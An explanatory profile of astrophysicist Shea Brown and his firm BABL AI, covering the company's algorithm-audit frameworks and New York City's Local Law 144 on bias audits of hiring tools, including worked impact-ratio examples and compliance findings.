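# Shea Brown and BABL AI on auditing algorithms and New York City's bias audit law

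## Who Shea Brown is and what BABL AI does

Shea Brown is an astrophysicist who founded and runs BABL AI, a company in Iowa City that audits algorithms. These algorithms are computer programs that make or shape decisions about people, such as which job applicants a recruiter sees first, who gets a loan, and whom the police treat as a suspect. Many of these programs learn from past records and can learn the discrimination in them. Brown's remedy, taken from accounting, is to have an independent, trained outsider check the program against public criteria, much as an auditor checks a company's books. He has developed the idea in a series of papers with the philosophers Jovana Davidovic and Ali Hasan and other colleagues. He also sells these audits through BABL AI, and most of the published information about the company comes from the company itself or its staff.

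### From radio astronomy to algorithmic bias

Brown has a PhD in astrophysics from the University of Minnesota, according to *Shea Brown*, a profile on the site of ForHumanity, a non-profit that works on standards for algorithm audits. He then joined the physics and astronomy department at the University of Iowa, where his work included machine learning, or building programs that improve at a task by working through data. Telescopes collect far more data than astronomers can sort by hand. On the code-sharing site GitHub, Brown has posted a program for finding objects in astronomical data and some image filters for an Iowa class on astrophysical machine learning. He worked as a lumberjack in Maine before he went into astronomy, according to *BABL AI Founder Dr. Shea Brown Discusses AI Safety, Ethics, and Auditing* (Werner, 2025), by BABL AI's communications manager, Jeremy Werner.

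Brown says he changed fields and founded BABL AI because he had come across countless examples of bias in AI, according to Gutu's notes to a podcast interview, *Algorithmic Auditing... it's Not Rocket Science, it's Astrophysics*.

Brown's background in physics shows in how he thinks about bias. In *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?*, Brown (2026) treats it as a measurement problem. The auditor chooses a number that captures how the tool performs, divides the cases into groups, and looks for systematic differences. Measured this way, a hiring tool that performs badly on warehouse jobs shows the same pattern as one that performs badly on Black applicants. Discrimination law treats the two very differently, so the measurement alone does not settle what anyone should do about the result.

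Brown's current position at Iowa is unclear. Gutu and a 2024 copy of Brown's own GitHub page both give his title as Associate Professor of Instruction, a teaching rank. But the University of Iowa's *People*, the physics department's directory, had no entry for him at the start of December 2026. He has probably left the post, or at least the department.

### The company and its business

BABL AI gives 2018 as its founding year, and two earlier documents are consistent with that. In *Algorithm Auditing Framework*, a post from February 2021, Brown dated the early work with Davidovic and Hasan to three years earlier. *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, by Hasan, Brown and colleagues (2022), draws on four years of advising clients. The name took longer to settle, and Brown was still calling the team the Algorithmic Bias Lab in March 2023.

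In August 2026 BABL AI's *About Us* listed 23 people. Davidovic is a co-founder and the chief ethics officer. The other co-founders are Jeffery Recker, who runs operations, and Khoa Lam, a technical specialist who heads product. Hasan is a senior adviser, as are Benjamin Lange and Mitt Regan, who both worked on the 2022 paper. BABL AI's statement of principles, *The BABL Way*, names philosophy, data science and law as the staff's main disciplines, an unusual mix for a firm that tests software. Four of the 23 have the job title "AI Auditor". The list also includes seven advisers, a sales chief and a training manager, so the core auditing team looks small, though Lam and others audit too.

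The company sells audits, advice and courses. It specializes in auditing hiring software, and much of the demand for that work comes from New York City's Local Law 144. The law, which the city passed in 2021 and has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check those tools for bias every year. Employers must publish the results, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law.

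According to *BABL AI*, a case study on the UK government's website, the company developed its hiring audits specifically for New York City's bias audit law, and most of the systems it examines reduce a candidate to a simple score that recruiters use for ranking. One client is pymetrics, which makes hiring assessments and names BABL AI as its yearly auditor in *Understanding Your Assessment*, a summary for employers who use the product.

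Brown says an audit usually takes five to eight weeks. It follows ISAE 3000, an international standard that accounting firms use to vouch for things other than financial statements. The auditors first agree with the client which law or standard applies. They then plan their checks around where problems are most likely, carry them out against BABL AI's own criteria, and issue a report. The criteria cover the testing of the system, the client's assessment of the system's risks, and whether a named person is accountable for it.

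Clients can either test their own tool and have BABL AI verify the results, which sounds cheaper, or have BABL AI do the testing. Brown calls the second option more thorough. But the company advertises a process that is fast and cheap and "does not require integration into technical workflow". A buyer who relies on that advertising will presumably choose the first option, which includes less independent testing.

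Brown finds data the hardest part in practice. Vendors often have little or no information on the race or sex of the people their tool has scored, so the auditor has to infer those traits from other signals or find test data elsewhere. Brown advises clients to write down what they did and why. In his experience, regulators respond well to a reasoned effort and badly to an unexplained gap.

BABL AI's advisory work includes a programme that lends a company a part-time AI compliance officer, in effect a share of BABL AI's own research and audit staff. Its courses train auditors, lawyers and managers. Brown has written that people will doubt an audit's credibility if the auditor also consults for the vendor. A firm that sells both audits and advice therefore has to sell them to different clients.

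The other law that matters to the business is the EU AI Act, which classes hiring software as high-risk. Before anyone sells or uses such software, it must undergo a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. Brown noted in April 2026 that, for hiring tools, the company concerned may carry out the procedure itself.

### Assessment, assurance and audit

People in this field use "audit" for almost any examination of an algorithm. Brown and Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity proposed a stricter vocabulary in 2021, and Hasan and colleagues restated it in 2022. Their running example, a program that reads CVs and ranks candidates, shows how the terms differ.

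In an assessment, employees or hired advisers examine a program for the organisation that owns or uses it, and the two sides agree beforehand how much of the assessment, if any, the public will see. For example, the vendor of the CV-ranking program might hire advisers to find out whether it is fair. They might check whether the ranking relies on school names or hobbies that stand in for race or class, test it with CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and ask recruiters how they interpret the scores. They then tell the vendor what they found and how to improve.

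An auditor examines the vendor on behalf of a third party, which may be the applicants, the public or a regulator. The auditor must be independent, apply rules that anyone can read, and give a yes-or-no answer on whether the program complies. The job does not include coaching the vendor towards a better result.

In the 2022 paper, assurance, like an audit, requires an independent examiner and must benefit an outside party, but the other requirements are looser. The result may be a grade, a score or a written judgement, and the criteria may be principles with no legal force, such as the OECD's on AI. Hasan and colleagues concede that such principles are harder to apply objectively and consistently. If the outside examiner of the CV program gave it a B for transparency, that would be assurance under these definitions, while a finding that it met a legal requirement would be an audit.

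Hasan and colleagues counted Local Law 144 and the EU AI Act among their examples of audits, but both fit the definition badly. New York's law requires an independent auditor and public results, but the auditor reports a set of ratios rather than the verdict the definition calls for. If the CV program put forward 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women would be 0.75, below the 0.8 that American regulators traditionally treat as a warning sign. Brown's own guide for clients says that such a figure does not automatically mean a violation. Under the EU Act, a vendor that checks its own hiring tool has carried out what the paper would class as an internal assessment, however demanding the paperwork. BABL AI has also loosened its own usage. It now calls itself an assurance firm and uses "assurance" for pass-or-fail compliance work too.

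Still, the distinction between serving the client and serving the public is sound, and it helps classify the company's early work. Hasan and colleagues wrote that assessments were then the main way of examining the social effects of algorithms, because few laws or settled criteria existed to audit against. Steady demand for audits came only with a law that set a yearly deadline. The group's practical lessons came from advisory work, which they couldn't describe directly because of client confidentiality. ForHumanity's profile calls BABL AI "a research consultancy", which was about right by the paper's definitions.

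### The 2023 study of AI governance

BABL AI also studied how organisations govern their AI when no audit is planned. Davidovic, Brown, Hasan, Lam, Lange and Regan spent a year on surveys, interviews and a literature review, partly funded by the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab. They asked which tools organisations in different sectors use, whether the tools work, and why.

*The Current State of AI Governance* (Brown, 2023) reported that "significantly less than half" of the organisations that use or develop AI had any formal or substantial structure for governing it. Almost all of those that did had designed a framework and were, on average, just starting to put it into practice. They had not yet developed ways to measure whether it worked. The team also found that organisations had trouble hiring people with the right skills and seldom involved anyone from outside, and that workplace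 culture affected whether staff adopted the new rules.

Brown's summary includes neither a percentage for "significantly less than half" nor the number of organisations that took part, so the finding is a rough impression of the field in 2022 and early 2023, not a baseline for later surveys. It was also convenient for a company that sells governance advice. The missing measures are the more telling result, because without them an auditor has a policy to read but very little evidence to test. The company presented the study on its podcast, Lunchtime BABLing, in the episode *AI Governance Report & Auditor Training*, where it also announced a new training programme for auditors.

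### The podcast and the talks

Brown speaks most often on *Lunchtime BABLing with Dr. Shea Brown* (Recker and Brown), which had reached episode 73 by late March 2026. He sometimes has guests and often appears with the sales chief, Bryan Ilg. In the spring of 2023, the show frequently covered the New York law. Brown (2023) explained the company's audit method for the law in one episode, and Brown (2023) went through the city's final rules in another.

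The audience has since widened. None of the twelve episodes between May 2025 and March 2026 was about the New York law. Five were about careers or training, including how to get into AI governance with no experience and what to do after a layoff. Most of the others were for managers who have found themselves responsible for AI at work. In May 2025 Brown presented a framework for deciding where AI is worth using, which starts with the value a business wants to create and leaves the choice of tool for later. In December he and his co-hosts argued that good governance lets a company move faster, and that one compliance officer cannot do the work alone.

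In two episodes in March 2026, Brown and Recker went through the risks of AI one by one. They discussed whether developers can ever fully stop language models from making things up, and why nobody should assume that what a model says is true. They also distinguished statistical bias, a measurable difference between groups, from illegal discrimination, and explained how bias can arise in a system that never sees demographic data.

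Outside the company's own channels, Brown mostly addresses people who work in risk. That summer, Werner (2025) announced his appearances on a compliance podcast about a Texas AI bill, on a Dutch radio programme, at a conference on AI for older people and in a webinar on ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A podcast for cybersecurity professionals followed in September. Werner (2023) reported that Brown had spoken with the BBC, Bloomberg Law and Semafor within a few weeks. According to a speaker's biography from GRC World Forums, which runs risk conferences, Brown has given testimony and advice on AI rules in the United States and the EU. He was also one of 15 experts whom the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology interviewed for a report on the assurance profession, according to Werner (2025), in *BABL AI Recognized by Ada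 Lovelace Institute as a Key Voice*.

Brown approaches AI safety as a tester. In *Ensuring LLM Safety*, an episode of Lunchtime BABLing about the large language models behind chatbots, he argued that a company needs evaluations both to reduce risk and to show that it complies with the law. He urged listeners to consider the people and setting around a model as well as the range of inputs it might receive. In February 2026 he launched a five-week course for about 30 people in testing and red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. He called practical training of that kind one of the field's most serious gaps.

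Brown's 2026 essays apply the same test to newer systems and rules. Brown (2026) credited the growing body of work on keeping AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, safe while they run, but stated his reservation in the title, *Runtime Guardrails Are Only as Good as They Are Effective*. In May, after Australia's financial regulator wrote to industry about how large banks, insurers and pension funds were adopting AI, he responded to the popularity of continuous monitoring with *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*. By June, Brown (2026) had returned to hiring tools with a guide to a new Connecticut law, which he called the most comprehensive AI statute any American state had yet passed.

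## How BABL AI says an algorithm should be judged

Over three papers, Brown and his colleagues narrowed what they wanted an auditor to do. In 2021 they wanted the auditor to weigh every way an algorithm might harm the people it affects. By 2024 they wanted the auditor to check a system against a published list of criteria and pass or fail it. They still wanted the ethical questions answered, but by the company under audit instead of the auditor.

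### Scoring an algorithm against people's interests

Brown, Davidovic and Hasan published the first version of the method in *The algorithm audit* in January 2021. They thought earlier proposals were either too abstract to use or too focused on technical measures of fairness. In their method, an auditor looks for ways an algorithm damages people's rights and interests, and traces the damage to a feature of the algorithm or to the way people use it. A regulator could use the method to enforce a law, a vendor to find its own risks, or an investor to decide which companies to avoid.

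This is a loose use of "audit". *Taxonomy* (Carrier and Brown, 2021), published the next month, defines the term more strictly. Under its definitions, most services then on offer were assessments or consulting at best.

The auditor starts with the context, asking what the algorithm is for, who uses it, what they do with its output, and whether a person can overrule it. The auditor also asks whether the training data represent the people it will be used to judge, and what injustices already exist in the human decisions it will replace. For example, the scores from a program that rates loan applicants may be biased, but much of the harm may come from what a loan officer does with them. The same code can therefore get very different results in two settings.

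The auditor then lists everyone with something at stake. For a program that marks school essays, the list includes students, parents, teachers, the school, the vendor, the education regulator and society. It also separates groups within these categories, such as students of colour, because one program can affect different groups very differently.

The next step is to score the algorithm on 13 metrics in five categories.

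| Category | What the auditor scores |
|---|---|
| Bias | Statistical bias (results that are systematically off); societal bias (results that repeat an existing disadvantage) |
| Effectiveness | Accuracy; stability when the input changes trivially; efficient use of data |
| Transparency | Whether people can learn how the algorithm works, why it gave a result, that someone is using it, and what happens to their data |
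| Direct impacts | Potential for misuse; infringement of legal rights |
| Security and access | Who can use the algorithm; who can get at its data |

"Algorithm" here includes both code and decisions about how to use it, such as the cut-off below which a landlord's screening program rejects every applicant. The auditor should find out how the landlord or vendor chose that cut-off, and test how a small change to it would affect applicants from different social and economic groups.

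A bad score on one metric may matter a great deal for one interest and hardly at all for another. The auditor records this in a relevancy matrix, a grid with interests on one side and metrics on the other. In each cell, the auditor rates how much a bad score on that metric could threaten that interest. The ratings should depend on the context, not the test results, so one team can fill in the grid while another tests the program.

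Brown and colleagues fill in part of a grid for the essay-marking program, using two of the students' interests, privacy and non-discrimination. Societal bias has high relevance to non-discrimination but low relevance to privacy, since a program can mark poorer students down without exposing anything about them. Transparency about data use and collection has high relevance to privacy. Its relevance to non-discrimination is medium, because the vendor might use students' essays to update the program, which could compound a bias.

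The metric scores that complete this example are invented. Suppose the auditor finds that equally good essays get nearly the same mark whatever the student's background. The program then scores high on societal bias, where a high score means good performance. But the vendor keeps the essays and trains on them without telling anyone, so the program scores low on transparency of data use and collection. Each result pairs a metric score with a relevancy score, in that order.

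| Student's interest | Societal bias | Transparency of data use and collection |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | (high, low) | (low, high) |
| Non-discrimination | (high, high) | (low, medium) |

The auditor looks for (low, high), a bad score on something that matters a lot, which appears here in the privacy row. That pair alone would be enough for a privacy regulator to start asking questions, while a vendor would want an explanation and a fix, such as telling students and asking for their consent. The (low, medium) pair is a milder warning. The program marks students fairly today, but further training on their essays could change that without their knowledge.

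The grid's great strength is that an auditor can't stop after testing for bias and finding none. A bias test would have missed the privacy problem. But the method has no rubric for deciding when a score is low, and no rule for weighing one interest against another, so two careful auditors could disagree about the same program. Brown and colleagues call the method a sketch that is not yet ready to implement. They also admit that the direct impacts don't fit it neatly, because nobody can judge misuse without already thinking about whom it would hurt.

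### The metrics objection

Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, cited the 2021 paper as an example of the field's excessive focus on measuring performance. They wrote that the paper's five categories describe an algorithm's behaviour robustly but are of limited use for assessing the algorithm in its historical and social setting.

This is an unfair description of the paper. The auditor has to describe the setting before scoring any metric or rating its relevance, and the paper ends by endorsing the same criticism, that ethicists dwell on technical detail and ignore power. In *The Algorithm Audit*, a post on the journal's blog, Brown (2021) explained that he and his co-authors kept the metrics apart from the interests to make the auditor think about each stakeholder explicitly. Pedeferri (2021), a sympathetic outsider, had also treated context as the critical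 point that other audits had missed, in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also titled *The Algorithm Audit*.

Sloane and colleagues had a better argument, about whether a tool's premise is true. Some hiring software claims to judge trustworthiness from a candidate's face in a video interview. If faces don't reveal trustworthiness, it hardly matters that the software scores men and women equally. Sloane and colleagues therefore want the auditor to write down what a tool assumes and where the assumption came from. They did this for four products, including pymetrics, now a BABL AI client. They traced pymetrics' premise, that playing games can predict success at work, to the eugenic belief that ability is innate and that tests can reveal it.

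The 2021 method could catch some of this. Its accuracy metric includes any gap between what a vendor promised and what the product does, so an auditor could mark down an emotion detector that fails to detect emotions. But the auditor needs the right answers to compare with. If the vendor's staff had labelled the test faces "trustworthy" by instinct, the program could score well by matching those labels. In 2022, Hasan and colleagues warned that a tester needs an independent way of knowing the truth, and wanted assessors to ask whether the information a hiring tool uses is a reliable and fair sign of a qualified candidate. These recommendations addressed the problem, but they were part of the group's advisory work.

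### Deciding what to test

The 2022 paper describes that advisory work and a simpler way to set priorities than the grid. The assessors first collect possible harms from research, news reports and conversations with users, developers and support staff. They don't rank the harms yet, because an early ranking might lead them to overlook one that nobody had thought hard about. Once the list is long enough, they group the harms by the product feature that causes them and ask whether the product needs that feature. If it doesn't, the client can remove it, which also removes the risk.

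They then estimate each risk with a short formula:

expected risk = likelihood of the harm × magnitude of the harm

They do the same sum for the closest alternative without AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recruiters wrongly reject 12 in every 100 qualified applicants, whatever their race, and that a CV-ranking program rejects 8. If three-quarters of the applicants are white and the rest are Black, that 8 could be an average of 6 for white applicants and 14 for Black applicants, who would then be worse off than with the recruiters. Hasan and colleagues similarly argue that a self-driving car that hits fewer pedestrians than human drivers do may still pose a serious ethical risk if the harm falls more heavily on people of colour.

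The comparison stops an assessor from blaming a program for existing problems. It can also lead the assessor to excuse too much, since almost any program looks good next to a prejudiced recruiter. The multiplication is also less exact than it looks, because there is no common unit for measuring a lost job and a loss of privacy.

The ranking determines what the bias test measures, since a tester can't check everything and "is it biased?" is too vague to test. With the CV program, the tester has to choose whether to count the good candidates it misses or the bad ones it recommends. Missing good candidates is unfair to them and defeats the purpose of the tool. In medicine or engineering, recommending bad ones is a serious concern too. The tester also has to decide which groups to compare. These choices also determine what data the test needs. If a vendor lacks usable records, the tester has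 to make up CVs, and can only do that sensibly after deciding which failure to look for.

The test results then go back into the ranking of harms. Some remedies are not technical. Hasan and colleagues found that users were often harmed because they misunderstood a system, and that a clear explanation at the right moment could have prevented the harm.

This discretion gives an assessor room to please the client. To guard against that, the group finalized the scope of the test after the ethical assessment and the data before testing began, since adding or dropping a few records can change the result when the dataset is small. They recommended that separate people choose the data and run the test, but their own team was too small for that.

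Hasan and colleagues thought that commissioned assessments mattered more than audits at the time, partly for lack of laws to audit against, and partly because an assessor can work closely with developers and investigate concerns that no checklist covers. They expected assessments to stay important even after audits became routine, partly because assessors' findings could help others write good audit criteria. This view suited a consultancy's interests, but it was reasonable. They acknowledged that an assessment is less independent than an audit and that, without a committed client, the advice "may come to nothing".

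### The criterion audit

Once New York's law was in force, the group had legal requirements to audit against. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposed the "criterion audit", in which an independent outsider decides whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The system must satisfy every condition on the auditor's list, and the auditor must be able to settle each one unambiguously from evidence.

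Lam and colleagues require four things of such an audit. The criteria must be standardised and public, so that readers know what the auditor checked. The audit must measure compliance with a particular law or standard. The auditors must have standardised training and accreditation, and be held to professional standards. The public must see the results, at least in a restricted form that protects security and trade secrets.

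The audit has five steps:

1. **Scoping.** The auditor learns how the system works and what testing the company has done, through a questionnaire or interviews.
2. **Documents.** The company submits evidence for each criterion. The auditor reviews it, asks for more if necessary and forms a first opinion.
3. **Verification.** The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for instance by examining official messages or watching staff repeat a calculation.
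4. **Report.** The auditor publishes the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The company may first correct factual errors and important omissions.
5. **Certification.** The system receives a certificate stating whether it passed or failed.

Under this scheme, the company ranks the harms and the auditor checks that it did so properly. For example, the criteria written for New York's law require a risk assessment that considers both the likelihood and the severity of harm, so a company must follow the 2022 advice to pass.

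The auditor still needs judgement. Suppose a company's risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results. Equal recommendation rates for men and women would mean little if the men were on page one and the women on page four. Lam and colleagues want the auditor who reads the risk assessment to warn the one checking the numbers, so that the second auditor can ask whether the company measured the right thing.

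A pass or fail is more useful to a regulator or a buyer than a grid of paired scores. It also suits large organisations, some of which use hundreds of algorithms and couldn't commission a philosophical inquiry into each. But the audit can be no better than the law behind it, as Lam and colleagues accept. If the law is too broad, the audit has no force, and if it is too rigid, auditors end up ticking boxes. The New York criteria that Lam and colleagues wrote never require evidence that a hiring tool's scores predict good work. The complaint by Sloane and colleagues therefore applies more to the 2024 audit than to the 2021 paper they criticised.

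Other researchers have since tried to bring back the advice. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, credit the criterion audit as one of the few frameworks that cover the whole process, and they build on it. But they associate audits with punishment after the fact, and prefer an outsider who interviews everyone involved, scores the system against good practice and recommends improvements. They tried this on a document-tagging tool at a private company and a housing tool at a public agency, and report early signs that it finds problems specific to each system. They can combine advice with independence because they require less independence than Lam and colleagues, who demand real safeguards against conflicts of interest. For Kim and colleagues, a "third party" need only come from outside the team that builds and runs the system.

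### Should the auditor run the tests?

BABL AI sells two kinds of audit. The five steps apply to the kind in which the company does the testing and the auditor checks the evidence, which Lam and colleagues call indirect verification. In the other kind, direct assessment, the auditor tests the model or talks to the people it affects. Lam and colleagues admit that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping, where an auditor approves whatever the company submits. They chose indirect verification anyway, partly because it is more efficient, especially at companies with internal audit teams. They also argue that it can make the auditor more independent, because auditors who run the tests may lack the "critical distance" to judge how good those tests were.

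The second reason has some merit, because if BABL AI tests a hiring tool badly, it is the wrong firm to grade the test. But job applicants mainly want to know whether the tool discriminates, and the audited company has far more to lose from the answer than the auditor does. Indirect verification therefore leaves the testing to the party with the stronger motive to cheat. A second auditor could review the first one's tests, which would provide the critical distance without leaving the testing to the company.

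Suppose a vendor has records from three clients, where the ratios of women's to men's selection rates are 0.74, 0.78 and 0.86. The vendor submits only the third set, saying that this client is the most typical. An honest auditor watches the staff repeat the calculation, sees that it gives 0.86 and accepts it. The result is misleading even though every document is genuine. The New York criteria require the company to justify its choice of data, so a sharp auditor might ask about the other clients, but auditors who chose the data themselves wouldn't have to rely on the vendor's answer.

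A less scrupulous vendor could alter the records. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, list the criterion audit among frameworks that define independence as freedom from contractual or financial conflicts. They argue that an audit should also be graded on whether the audited party could have changed the evidence without detection. By that measure, an auditor with no ties to the vendor can still produce a weak audit.

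Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, go further in proposing audits for companies that build the most capable AI models. They distrust companies "checking their own homework", and want auditors to set the measures themselves instead of approving the company's choice. They rank audits on four levels of assurance, which rise as the auditor relies less on what the company says. Auditors run some tests of their own even at the lowest level, so a purely documentary audit would fall below it. BABL AI could reply that a CV-ranking program is less dangerous than a model that can help with cyberattacks, and doesn't justify the expense of such an audit. That is fair, but it defends indirect verification on cost, and the claim about independence still looks weak.

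All the paper's authors worked for BABL AI, which had been using the framework for paid audits since 2022, as they disclose.

As a compromise, an auditor of hiring software could repeat a sample of the company's tests and add some data that the auditor chooses. Brundage and colleagues have auditors repeat a sample at the second of their four levels, to confirm that the company ran its tests as described. Lam and colleagues' framework also allows auditors to mix the two approaches. This would cost more, though, and a company that can choose its auditor may pick one that doesn't do the extra testing.

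## New York City's bias audit law: what BABL AI asked for and what followed

Local Law 144 is narrower than BABL AI wanted. Brown wrote to DCWP three times between June 2022 and January 2023, while it was drafting its rules. DCWP accepted several of his technical requests in the final rules, but not the two that mattered most, which concerned the range of tools the law covers and whether an audit should examine more than numbers. Few employers have published an audit since, and the city has made little effort to find out whether the others are breaking the law.

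### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), software whose score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must get a yearly bias audit, post a summary of it online, and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice of the tool and of the qualifications and characteristics it will assess. Candidates can ask for another kind of assessment, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

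The audit itself is mostly arithmetic. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor first calculates a rate for each group. For a tool that picks people out, perhaps for an interview, this is the selection rate, or the share of the group's applicants who move forward. For a tool that gives scores, it is the scoring rate, or the share of the group with a score above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then compares each group with the one that does best:

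impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the highest group's rate

In one of DCWP's examples, 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women move forward. The selection rates are 48 per cent and 47 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.979.

The auditor does the same for race and ethnicity, and then for combinations of race and sex, which can reveal gaps that don't show up in the simpler comparisons. In another DCWP example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". The ratio is 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian applicants, but only 0.33 for Asian women. Of the 12 Asian women, 3 score above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men, one of the groups tied for the highest rate. One more Asian woman above the median would have raised the ratio to about 0.44, so readers need to know how small the groups are.

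### Brown's three letters

Brown (2022) first wrote in June 2022 with questions from BABL AI's work with clients, asking whether an employer's own audit department could do the audit and whether an auditor could also sell advice to the same client. DCWP published draft rules in September. Brown (2022) responded in *Public Comments on the Proposed Rules for Local Law 144 of 2021*, warning that the draft would let a company's own staff audit a tool even if they answered to the same managers as its developers. He suggested following the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 US law on company audits. DCWP tightened the definition in December. Brown (2023) welcomed that change in *Public Comments on the Proposed Rules for Local Law 144 of 2021* and asked for three more.

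| Request | Met? | What the final rules do |
|---|---|---|
| Make auditors more independent | Mostly | Bar anyone who works for the employer or vendor, has a financial interest in either, or has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool; do not define "using" or "developing", or mention advisory work |
| Make clear whether audits must cover combinations of race and sex | Yes | Require them |
| Allow test data | Yes | Allow it when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit; the published summary must explain where the data came from |
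| Allow auditors to infer race and sex | No | Have auditors report how many people are of unknown race or sex |
| Say whether an auditor may verify a company's own tests | No | Give no direct answer |
| Drop the definition of "substantially assist" | No | Keep it unchanged |
| Drop the definition of machine learning | Partly | Keep it, with one condition fewer |
| Show the number of applicants for scoring tools | Yes | Require it |
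| Add a basic risk assessment | No | Require only the calculations |

The letters' influence is hard to judge because DCWP attributed its changes to comments from employers, vendors, law firms and advocacy groups. The second draft alone drew 175 pages of written comments, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

The definition of "substantially assist" limited the law the most. DCWP counts a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Brown wrote that employers very rarely use software this way. A recruiter typically sees the score on a screen with the candidate's profile and other information, so the employer can say that the score was only one factor. He wanted DCWP to delete the definition, arguing that employers buy these tools because they expect substantial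 help from them. Brown was right about the loophole, though BABL AI had an interest in a broader law, since every tool it covered would need an auditor.

The definition of machine learning also excludes some tools. The law covers a tool only if a computer chose at least some of its inputs or set how much weight they receive. If a manager decides to give 20 points to graduates of one college, the resulting ranking falls outside the law, however much it discriminates. DCWP dropped a condition about how developers refine a model, but this did not extend the law to the simple programs that worried Brown.

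DCWP's later guidance on inferring race and sex was stricter than its rules. The guidance forbids the practice, according to Lam and colleagues, although conversations with officials led BABL AI to believe that it might be acceptable in test data. A vendor that never asked applicants for their race therefore can't estimate it from their names to make its ordinary hiring records usable.

Some employers wanted a weaker law. The hospital group NYU Langone Health asked for a health care exemption in a comment on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, DCWP's page for the rules. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year, and objected that waiting ten business days would prolong staff shortages. DCWP gave no exemption, but an employer can post a standing notice on its website, which should avoid most of the delay. Another commenter, Mike Fetzer, wanted the city to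 remove statistical modelling and data analytics from the law's scope.

According to *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), civil rights advocates had pushed the city for years to regulate algorithms, starting with those its own agencies used. Groves and colleagues blame industry lobbying for narrowing the definition of an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) until most companies considered their tools exempt. On this point, BABL AI was closer to the advocates than to the companies that might hire it.

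### What BABL AI checks

BABL AI included in its own audits the risk assessment that DCWP had left out. Lam and colleagues list 14 criteria for the New York law, of which eight concern disparate impact, three governance and three risk assessment. The company must make someone responsible for the risk of bias, define that person's duties and show that they have been carried out. The person also needs enough influence to get the product changed. The risk assessment must be less than a year old and consider the tool from the point of view of several groups it affects. The law does not require the six governance and risk assessment criteria, but Lam and colleagues defend them as necessary for judging whether a company tested its tool carefully.

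The other eight also go beyond DCWP's rules in places. The company must explain any ratio below 0.8, the traditional warning level, and give a margin of error. It must disclose any user-adjustable setting that affects who gets selected. For tools that select people, it must also test whether the differences between groups are statistically significant (too large to attribute to chance).

DCWP's own hiring example shows why the significance test is useful. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, above the 0.8 threshold. But on the test BABL AI prescribes, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 times. The ratio for Native American women is 0.789, which is below 0.8, but there are only 17 of them, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. An employer who looked only at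 the threshold would investigate the result for Native American women and ignore the result for Black applicants, which is much stronger evidence of a disparity.

BABL AI's published audits under the law include those of Eightfold's matching model, which compares candidates with jobs, and RippleMatch's Fit Score. A company that chooses BABL AI takes on more work than the city requires and gets no legal credit for it. Lam and colleagues point out that a tool doesn't have to pass its audit. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.40, keep using the tool and comply fully with Local Law 144, although it might lose a discrimination case under another law.

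### What the ratios miss

A good ratio is weak evidence that a tool is fair. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, note that equal selection rates don't show that a tool judges anyone's qualifications accurately. A lottery would give every large group a ratio close to 1. The two authors also object that the ratio covers one step in a long process and may not show who got a job. Both work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for these audits and so gets business from the law they criticise.

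Brown had made a related argument in October 2022. In BABL AI's experience, bias often came from how employers set up a tool or how recruiters read its scores, and he proposed the risk assessment to catch such problems. His April 2026 guide to bias audits also lets the auditor choose the measure and groups, whereas DCWP's rules specify both.

The scoring rate is also flawed, because it ignores how far above the median people score. Holistic AI, another company that commented on the rules, warned that scores falling into two clusters could make the rate misleading. In an invented example, half the men and half the women score above a median of 50, but those men all get 90 and those women all get 55. The impact ratio for women is a perfect 1.00, yet if the recruiter calls only people who score above 80, no woman gets an interview.

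Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also complain that the law excludes small groups, which is an overstatement. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but must justify the omission and publish the group's size and rate, so a reader can calculate the ratio. Their criticism of the data is stronger. The rules generally require real hiring records, but these can come from other employers and cities, and some published audits appear to use applicants from outside New York. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino recommend using only New York records from the past 12 months.

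They also want regulators to choose a small share of audited systems at random and run them with the developer and the auditor, which New York does not do. These checks would give vendors some reason not to submit only their most flattering records, and would cost much less than having auditors test every tool themselves.

### Few employers publish an audit

About five months after enforcement began, 155 students posed as job seekers and looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that the students found audits from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent).

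These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use an AEDT, or might have decided that its tool falls outside DCWP's definition. It might also have had an audit done and not published the results. Outsiders can't tell which, and Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Two employers could use the same software and have different duties because one gives the score more weight than the other does. The city keeps no central register of audits, which makes checking even harder.

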